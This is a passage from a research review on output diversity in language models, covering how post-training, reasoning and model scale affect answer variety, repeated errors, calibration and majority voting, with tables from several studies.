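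In six models trained to use thinking, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised the share at every threshold. These models became more consistent because they were right more reliably. For 21.5% of the facts, GPT-5 usually gave the right answer to all four versions of the question only when it used thinking. Two of the four versions reversed the question, for example by giving the venue and asking for the band.

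The gains also depended on whether the model had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. In models trained to use thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not otherwise known, and less than 20% of those that were not stored. Because the questions needed no chain of deductions, the researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it already holds.

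The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, showed the opposite pattern. They had no special training for thinking, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. They were then more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time, as one would expect if reasoning mostly made their answers more varied. GPT-4.1, also prompted to reason, became modestly more reliable. Models may therefore need training in thinking to get the full benefit. But these model families also differ in size, data and other post-training, and the experiment cannot separate those causes.

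The Gemma 3 models became more reliable with size. When they answered without thinking, the share of facts they knew rose from 1% at 1 billion parameters to 10.5%, 23.8% and 36.8% at the larger sizes. The better-reasoning explanation depends on this kind of change, although here it may come more from stored knowledge than from reasoning.

### Longer answers to open questions

A better model's answers to a mathematics problem can vary less because it makes fewer mistakes, but many open questions have no wrong answers to eliminate. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the variety a model loses on such questions is poor content, and that much of the rest still appears within longer answers.

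They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 broader ones, such as who is the greatest woman in history. They sampled five responses to each question and measured the share of distinct words that each pair of responses had in common. GPT-4 rated the responses for helpfulness.

| Questions | Model | Words in common | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Average length |
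|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Base | 0.17 | 2.21 | 37 words |
| Controversial | Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 412 words |
| Broader | Base | 0.11 | 3.08 | 149 words |
| Broader | Chat | 0.34 | 4.94 | 552 words |

The chat model's responses were more alike, but they were also far longer and more helpful. For each of the broader questions, the researchers compared one chat response with five base-model responses to find out whether anything useful had disappeared. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat response covered each base response, from 1 (the base response was completely new information) to 5 (it was redundant). It also rated how helpful each base response was.

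Lake and colleagues found little sign that post-training had suppressed useful content. Base responses with information missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful, and helpful base responses mostly repeated what the chat response already contained. A simpler measure based on shared words gave the same result.

For the controversial questions, GPT-4 also classified each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, which could change from one response to the next. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so much more consistently. The researchers describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different responses express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one response covers several views. A reader of one response sees more viewpoints, even though the stance varies less across responses.

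Some of this change requires no training. When the researchers gave the base model written instructions and three example conversations, its stance also became more consistent and its responses more helpful.

The coverage test is good evidence that less varied responses need not contain less information. It is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because a model that presents both sides of every question, including the one about dinosaurs on the Ark, is consistent without being well informed. A 552-word response also has more room to include the content of a 149-word one, and GPT-4's ratings may have favoured longer responses. The models were small and are now old, none of the open ones had more than 7 billion parameters, and both sets of questions were in English.

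### Counting only usable outputs

Another way to keep poor responses from counting as variety is to compare only those that meet a quality threshold. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, using 108 programming tasks that described the input but left the program's purpose open. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The researchers counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. They counted two valid programs as different only if their results differed on at least one input. This method ignores differences in style and doesn't rely on another model's judgement.

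The researchers compared base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Measures that ignored quality mostly showed less variety after preference tuning. When only valid programs counted, the preference-tuned models produced more variety than the SFT models, by 0.77 standard deviations. The gain was 2.49 standard deviations for models trained with reinforcement learning, but too small to distinguish from chance for DPO models. A similar test used 100 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models again produced more variety, by 1.54 standard deviations.

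Most of the gain in programming came from writing more programs that worked. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Hypothetical numbers show how both results can hold:

| | SFT model | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 32 | 32 |
| Valid programs | 8 | 24 |
| Different valid programs | 7 | 14 |
| Different programs per program written | 22% | 44% |
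| Different programs per valid program | 88% | 58% |

A user who wants many working programs would prefer the second model. But its working programs are also more alike, so it produces less variety among good outputs as well as fewer bad ones. The comparison is further complicated because one version of the researchers' measure treats a working program and a broken one as different, and so counts some failures as variety.

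Larger models also produced somewhat more usable variety than smaller ones in both programming and writing. So greater ability can increase usable variety on tasks with many good answers, even though it tends to reduce variety on questions with one right answer.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is good evidence of a correct answer only if mistakes are unlikely to coincide. Suppose a model is right half the time, spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers, and gives the same answer twice. The chance that this answer is right is

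$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2/10} = \frac{0.25}{0.275} \approx 91\%$$

If five answers agree, the chance that they are correct rises to 99.99%. But if the model always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the chance is 50% whether two or fifty answers agree.

Independent sampling makes mistakes more likely to differ, but does not guarantee it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) explains that checking a model's answer at several points along one line of reasoning provides little confirmation because the checks share most of their history and tend to be wrong together. Separate attempts avoid this problem but still share a model and a question. If the model learned a misconception in training, or the question tends to elicit a wrong answer, every attempt may end in the same mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) discusses this as shared bias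 and links it to earlier work on systematic errors caused by models favouring probable text.

Different models can share the same bias. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. With so few options, some models would choose the same wrong one by chance, but the vote would have done better if their mistakes had been independent.

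Agreement among a single model's answers is a limited guide to whether the majority answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between the two in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but none was above 0.6. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which methods that use consistency to detect mistakes did worse than chance on errors that a model repeats.

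Post-training may make agreement among a model's answers a weaker sign that they are correct. In the base models that Choraria and colleagues tested, unusually varied responses were associated with mistakes, but this association was weak or absent in the instruct models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruct versions of six models and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased the error in the models' confidence by 13.1%. If confidence rises faster than accuracy, some of the extra consistency is not justified by greater accuracy. The same may be true of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose answers varied much less than those of its almost equally accurate base model.

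Even when reasoning improves accuracy, it can make the remaining mistakes more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, wrong answers still matched each other more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons limited to the problems that each setting got wrong. The effect on majority voting was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left 2.7 times fewer problems on which varied answers could change the outcome of a vote.

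## Whether variety also falls where no answer is right or the model is wrong

Greater accuracy does not explain why a model would name the same tree every time it is asked for one, or repeat the same mistake. Yet current models give strikingly uniform answers when no answer is best, and larger or further-trained models repeat more of their mistakes, so better reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is much less clear that answers to open questions keep getting more uniform as models improve.

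### Naming a tree

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 short prompts to 105 models from more than twenty developers. As in Parikh's test of output formats, almost every prompt named a category, such as "Name a tree", and one said only "Pick a word". Each model gave a one-word answer to each prompt in eight separate conversations, at a requested temperature of 1. Because the answers are single words, Parikh could compare them by exact match, without judging whether differently worded responses meant the same thing.

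Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. Answers varied most for virtues, with honesty at 23%. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity" and about 5% were "apple", the next most common.

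Parikh again scores each model by its surprisal, which for a single answer a is

$$s(a) = -\log_2\frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

n(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the number of answers they gave to that prompt, and V is the number of different answers. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores about 1 bit, and each further bit means the answer is half as common. A tree that no other model named scores nearly 10 bits. A model's average score over all its answers ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

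When Parikh removed the one-word rule, oak was still the first tree in 95% of the replies, so the rule did not create the uniformity. It did affect which names the models gave. For a painter, they mostly answered Picasso when limited to one word and favoured Vincent van Gogh otherwise.

A tendency to give the words they have read most often explains little of the models' pattern of answers. Their favourite answer was more common in general use than all their other answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables they named. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 different words the models picked. The favourite averaged 63% of the answers, but it would average 12% if models chose among these answers in proportion to word frequency.

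People's answers vary more than this. Psychologists have long asked people to list members of a category, and Parikh compared the models' answers with the first item each person listed. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sources share. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's.

| Answer | People | Models |
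|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 31% | 95% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 33% | 32% |
| United States, for a country | 66% | 0.2% |

The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, which explains the last row. A broader group would probably have varied more. However, the human figures measure how much different people agree. Someone who thinks of oak first might say oak all eight times, so these figures do not show that a single model repeats itself more than a single person does.

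### Repetition within a model and agreement between models

If each of ten models named the same tree every time it was asked, the models could differ from one another, but each would have zero answer variance. Parikh therefore also reports the number of different answers each model gave as a share of its attempts. The last column below shows that share multiplied by eight, and its lowest possible value is 1.

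| Model | Surprisal | Different answers in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 bits | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 1.61 bits | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.23 bits | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.06 bits | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.70 bits | 1.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 bits | 1.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.29 bits | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 bits | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 bits | 1.5 |

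In four of the six large model families (GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen), newer releases tend to give more conventional answers, with lower surprisal. For example, surprisal fell from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Across all six families, which also include Claude and DeepSeek, the rank correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27. It shrank to −0.12 when Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, and chance could easily produce a correlation that weak.

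Surprisal in Claude models at first followed the same trend, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model. It then rose to 1.76 for Fable 5, 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but only to between 1.19 and 1.35 for Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Claude's reversal was mostly a change in which answers it gave, with little change in how much they varied. Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight attempts, while most models said cheddar and apple. Sonnet 5.5's surprisal is close to that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it repeats its answers far more. The two columns should also be read separately for the GPT models. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-6.1 Sol, surprisal fell by almost half a bit as the models chose more popular answers, but the number of different answers barely changed. That number was already below two in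 eight attempts, so it could not have fallen much further.

The older and smaller models in the table varied more, as one would expect if capability reduced variety even here. But they have also had less or different post-training, and the census cannot separate its effect from that of capability. The sampling settings are also uncertain. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, so their providers probably ignore the setting.

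The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because V3.2 was made by training V3-0324 further, without a new base model. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. V3.2's extra variety came mostly from sampling less likely answers, since the gap in surprisal shrank from 1.6 bits to about 0.5 when the requested temperature was zero. Later training can evidently make a model's answers more varied as well as less varied.

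Reasoning can also make answers more conventional on questions with no right answer. Parikh switched reasoning off in 25 models that allow it, and average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. In 22 of the 25, answers were more conventional with the model's normal reasoning settings. Greater accuracy therefore can't explain uniformity on open questions, but some other effect of reasoning could. Surprisal reflects both repetition and agreement, and it is unclear how much each contributed to this result.

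### Metaphors, mottos and other free text

Most open requests call for more than one word, which makes variety harder to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They converted each response into a vector representing its meaning and calculated the similarity between pairs, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the responses had an average similarity above 0.8.

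Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of metaphors about time, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver.

The random pairs of responses for which they found a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 mostly answered different requests, so they don't show whether 0.8 is high for two answers to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took responses from 43 of the original models and selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8,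 depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from writing about the same subject in the same kind of text.

Some of the repetition remains after this correction. In the original study, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the repetition within models, finding an average similarity of 0.805 in 15 newer ones. They accept this measurement but dispute how much it can show about ideas.

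The metaphors are strongly concentrated, but in one cluster rather than two. A language model labelled what each response compared time to. Of the original responses, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, which was one of many rare comparisons. Of the newer models' responses, 80.5% used a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so these figures overstate how uniform metaphors usually are.

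Neither study compared the models' responses with people's. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of people might favour it as strongly as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human responses but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The models can still give less common answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor in the voice of a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not reliably rise. Similarly, when Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named twelve fruits instead of four, but 44% of the answers were durian.

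### Simulated people and survey answers

These studies examined finished chat models, so they show that answers are uniform but not why. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to testing the effect of preference optimisation. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In each pair, one model was trained on human or AI preferences, and the other had less of that training or none. The two models in a pair share a base model, but some pairs also differ in ways other than preference training.

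The researchers asked models which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". They simulated 150 people by varying the prompt, for instance by describing a person's age, home town and job, and asked each simulated person twice. They then compared the differences between people's colours with the difference between each person's two answers. If people have different associations, the differences between people should be larger. Real people scored 15.82 on this measure, and none of the models came close.

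Preference-trained models scored 0.495 lower on average than their partners, a difference too consistent to attribute to chance. But it is only about 3% of the human score, so this training probably explains little of the difference between models and people. The measure also averages the absolute gap for each simulated person, so random scatter in the answers can raise it. A lower score could therefore mean that the simulated people were more alike or that their answers scattered less.

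In a second test, people and models answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. The researchers used the answers to estimate the chance that a population holds more than one concept of each word. For people, this chance averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it in models by 0.079 on average, though not in the pair built on Google's Gemma. Unlike people, most models did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues suggest that developers may train models more carefully on political subjects, but did not test this.

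The survey experiment with GPT-3.5 was an early sign of the same problem. Park and colleagues called its near-zero variation the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of preference and morality as if each had one right answer. In every one of about 1,000 runs, it judged it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, a view shared by 83% of people. Giving the model random demographic details did not change its answer. The model was not uniform on every moral question, though, since it approved of diverting the trolley to kill one person instead of five in 36% of runs.

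Some of this uniformity depended on the order of the options. Six of nine near-unanimous answers stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order. One of the other three questions offered a 1% chance of kissing a favourite film star or a 1% chance of 50 dollars. The model chose the kiss in every run with the original order and in 54% of runs with the reverse order. The same can happen on multiple-choice benchmarks. If a model favours an option for its position, it will give the same answer on every rerun with the options in that order, whether or not it can work out the correct one.

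Much of the other evidence does not carry over to benchmarks. Nothing penalises a model for always answering "oak" when asked to name a tree, whereas training on checkable problems penalises a popular wrong answer. The similarity of two essays says little about whether two solutions to a problem will reach the same number. Agreement between different models does not change how much each model's own answers vary. The single-word prompts are closest to benchmark questions because they test which answer a model chooses rather than how it words it, but they show only that a model can be consistent without being right. Whether this happens on benchmarks depends on how the model behaves when it is wrong.

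### Mistakes that repeat

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* grouped 500 test problems by how many of the base model's 256 attempts were right, and found that answer entropy fell after RLVR in every group, from the easiest to the hardest. In the smaller of the two Qwen models, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share of problems solved at least once hardly changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%.

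Better reasoning cannot explain the drop in entropy on the hardest problems, because the model barely improved on them. Of the problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, 61.1% stayed in that range after training and 16.7% dropped to zero.

The training method probably explains this. If every attempt at a problem fails, that problem has no effect on the model. The model's answers to hard problems therefore depend mostly on what it learns from easier ones, and a habit that helps with easier problems may lead it to the same wrong answer each time on a hard one. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes the model more consistent in general, including when it is wrong.

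This is good evidence that post-training can reduce answer variance without improving accuracy, but the training was RLVR, not preference optimisation. The models had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and there were only about 14 test problems that the smaller one never solved. Narrowing on those problems also could not have changed how much the benchmark score varied between reruns, since every wrong answer scores zero.

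Larger models also repeat a greater share of their mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave trivia and science questions to nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the greedy answer to each question with 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. As the models grew, other mistakes became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so.

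The larger models mainly made fewer inconsistent errors. If wrong answers stayed scattered, as the better-reasoning explanation predicts, errors of both kinds should have become less common. Tan and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases acquired in supervised training. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so the results cannot separate these causes.

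These mistakes were usually specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In the census, by contrast, models from different developers settled on the same tree. The overlap in errors must be low partly because the larger Llama model could answer some of the questions correctly. Still, a shared tendency to give conventional answers does not seem to explain most repeated factual errors.

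Tan and colleagues also measured how much worse consistency checks work when a model repeats its mistakes. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a method based on disagreement among samples ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time when the mistakes varied, but only 46% when they repeated.

### Whether consistency still matches accuracy

A model's consistency is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 90% of attempts on a set of questions. If that answer is right on 90% of the questions, the model's accuracy justifies its consistency. If it is right on only 70%, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

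*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why base models should be well calibrated when they answer directly. They are trained to assign accurate probabilities to text. If a base model gave one answer 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that answer's probability, and ordinary training should make such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can predict, before answering, how likely it is to give each answer. Reward-based training provides no such pressure, because a right answer earns the same reward whether or not the model is well calibrated.

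The experiments support this account. Many instruction-tuned models gave their most common answer more often than that answer was right. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version trained only with SFT were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This is direct evidence that preference optimisation can make answers more consistent than their accuracy justifies, though it comes from a single family of small models.

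Models can also be underconfident. When instruction-tuned models reasoned step by step through GSM8K problems, their most common answer was right more often than its frequency implied. On harder mathematics problems, the same kind of model was overconfident. A level of agreement that is not justified on harder problems may therefore be fully justified on easy arithmetic.

RLVR can make overconfidence worse even as it improves accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and sampled eight answers to each problem in a competition set. The model's confidence rose steadily during training, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. As a remedy, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) supplements the usual reward for correct answers with one designed to make agreement among a model's answers track correctness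 again.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Developers who train and select models for such scores favour definite answers, even where the model has little basis for them.

A model that answers one wording of a question consistently can also give different answers when the question is reworded slightly. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. Differences between paraphrases made up a larger share of the total variance in the chat model's answers, and the paper suggests that post-training may tie a model too closely to particular wordings. But that share would also rise if the chat model's answers to each wording varied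 less, so the result does not prove that rewording changed its answers more.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that calibration error had little to do with accuracy, except that a very accurate model has little room to be overconfident. A model that is right 95% of the time can have an average confidence at most 5 points above its accuracy. If overconfidence does not grow with accuracy, it cannot be why the more accurate of two post-trained models usually gives more consistent answers. Overconfidence better explains why a post-trained model is more consistent than its own base model.

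## How much of the lost variety was error

If post-training mainly removes mistakes, a model's correct outputs should stay about as varied as before. They should become more alike if post-training narrows the model's outputs whether or not they are right. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure the size of each effect.

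### Thirteen versions of one model

They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. All 13 have 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 were built from it. Three are from the Think line, which was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two reasoning models, followed by DPO and RLVR. Three are from the Instruct line, which started from Think's SFT model and was trained on broader data without written-out reasoning, followed by DPO and RLVR. The other six, called RL-Zero, were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

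Each model responded 16 times to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that ranged from arithmetic and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final responses. Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between pairs of responses to the same prompt, again calculated from vectors. It is 0 when all the vectors are the same and close to 1 when the responses are unrelated.

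Averaged over the 15 tasks, this distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. Most of Think's drop happened during SFT. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. On story prompts, Think's wording became more varied, with its measure of distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, while its distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

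### Correct outputs only

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance twice, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones, if there were at least two. On HumanEval, the distance between the base model and the finished Instruct model fell by 0.318 over all outputs but by only 0.032 over correct ones, so about 10% of the loss remains when errors are excluded.

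The table shows the same calculation for each task, next to the share the paper gives in its text. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format, and MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share of the loss that remains | Share given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
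| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two sets of shares roughly agree except on MBPP. The stated 38% for MBPP is probably a mistake, because 38% is exactly the share of Instruct's loss that disappears when only correct programs count. The remaining share on MBPP is also 65% in the Think model's figures. So most of the lost variety was among correct outputs on all six tasks except HumanEval.

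HumanEval is also the least reliable case. The paper gives the base model's accuracy there as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. By the lower count, the base model solved only 14% of the problems (about 23 of 164) at least once in 16 attempts. Nearly all its answers were wrong, so most of the variety that training could remove was among wrong answers. In addition, 20% to 30% of the benchmark's text matches the SFT sets used in post-training, so the later models may be repeating solutions they have seen.

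The comparison has a related flaw on all six tasks, because the base model's correct outputs come mostly from problems that are easy for it, while the finished models' come from a wider range. On the geometry problems, the base model was right 23% of the time and Think 51%. If correct solutions to easy problems tend to resemble one another, the base model's variety would be higher if measured on the problems that Think can solve, and the true narrowing would be greater than the table shows.

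We can also learn little about final answers from these shares. Every correct solution to a given GSM8K problem ends in the same number, before and after training. The 65% of the loss that remains on GSM8K is therefore a loss of variety in how the model explains its answer, and it cannot make a benchmark score steadier. This split does not measure whether the wrong answers also became more uniform.

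### What the vectors miss

Two programs can have similar text but work differently, or the reverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared the structure of correct programs. They converted each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its loops, conditions and expressions are nested, and measured the share of smaller branches that two programs did not have in common.

| | Base | Instruct | Think |
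|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| MBPP | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The paper describes Think's correct HumanEval programs as structurally uniform, but only by comparing their 0.53 with a figure of 0.89 from MBPP. Within HumanEval, structure hardly narrowed. It clearly narrowed on MBPP, where the structural difference among Think's correct programs fell by about one third, while their distance in meaning, measured with vectors, fell by two thirds.

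The size of the narrowing in code depends heavily on the measure, and sometimes the measures move in opposite directions. When the Instruct line went through DPO, the variety among its correct MBPP programs fell from 0.098 to 0.059 as measured by the vectors, but rose from 0.68 to 0.78 as measured by structure. The vectors come from a model for comparing English sentences, so they may reflect comments and variable names as much as what a program does.

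### With the reasoning switched off

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could itself make its answers more alike. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block so that the same model had to answer immediately. In the table below, quality means accuracy for every task except summaries, where it is how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

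| Task | Quality, reasoning on | Quality, off | Distance, on | Distance, off | Distance, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93% | 75% | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.172 |
| MATH, algebra | 77% | 49% | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.146 |
| HumanEval | 88% | 56% | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.411 |
| Reddit summaries | 38% | 13% | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 98% | 50% | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 |

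Without reasoning, the model became much less accurate on mathematics and programming, and its responses stayed as uniform or became more so. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training has built the uniformity into the model's weights and that no change of format can restore the variety. They state this for every task, but it does not hold for the summaries, where the model regained more than two thirds of the variety it had lost on CNN/Daily Mail and over 80% on Reddit. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the regained variety probably comes from bad summaries.

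Turning reasoning off almost certainly made the final answers to mathematics problems more varied too, although the vectors barely changed. With reasoning on, the model solved 77% of the algebra problems in a single attempt and 79% at least once in 16. With reasoning off, the figures were 49% and 68%, so the model must have been right on some attempts and wrong on others for at least about a fifth of the problems. By a separate measure, the solutions also contradicted one another more often. Two solutions to the same problem share most of their words even if one ends in 12 and the other in 15, and vectors for whole passages apparently don't reflect such differences.

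The experiment is therefore good evidence that the uniform style of Think's solutions does not depend on reasoning first. But reasoning did make the final answers to these problems more accurate and less varied, much as it did in the factual recall tests with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the accuracy lost without reasoning may be due to the unfamiliar format, since Think's training had always included reasoning.

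### Who gains from a vote

Majority voting helps only if a model's answers differ, so the gain from a vote is another sign of how much variety remains. On GSM8K, a vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and Think's by 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's nearly identical answers.

Much of the difference in how much the models gain from voting comes from their starting scores. Every model in the study solved 94% to 97% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, and voting can't raise a score above that level because it only chooses among answers the model gave. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it could have gained four points at most, while the base model could have gained almost 40.

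The algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because three of the models have nearly the same accuracy there:

| Model | Accuracy | Distance among correct solutions | Gain from voting | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, reasoning off | 49% | 0.055 | 7 points | 68% |
| RL-Zero, trained on mathematics | 49% | 0.119 | 15 points | 79% |
| Base | 50% | 0.119 | 9 points | 76% |

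The paper compares Think and RL-Zero. RL-Zero's correct solutions were twice as varied as Think's, and it gained twice as much from voting. A difference in starting score cannot explain the larger gain. But the base model's correct solutions were exactly as varied as RL-Zero's, and it gained only about two points more than Think. Variety among correct solutions is therefore a poor predictor of the gain. This is expected, because a vote counts only final answers, and the gain depends on how widely the wrong ones scatter.

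On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. Think's accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.9%, and the base model's fell nearly as much, from 10.0% to 8.6%, although its answers were almost five times as varied. Karouzos and colleagues say that lost diversity amplifies the error when a model's most common answer is wrong. But the misconceptions were evidently the most common answers before any post-training, and voting selects the most common answer however varied the answers are.

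On TruthfulQA, however, the base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts to 28.5% of the questions, and Think to only 19.3%. Some correct answers that the base model occasionally produced had become too rare to appear. On the algebra and geometry problems this share rose, from 50% to 60% for geometry.

### Counting solutions with pass@k

The chance that at least one of k attempts is right, pass@k, shows whether a model has lost correct answers along with wrong ones. To estimate it for one problem, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

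$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, a problem counts as solved even if the model very rarely gets it right.

Suppose a base model is right 30% of the time on one problem and 2% of the time on another. After RLVR, it is right 95% of the time on the first and never on the second. Its average accuracy has tripled, from 16% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

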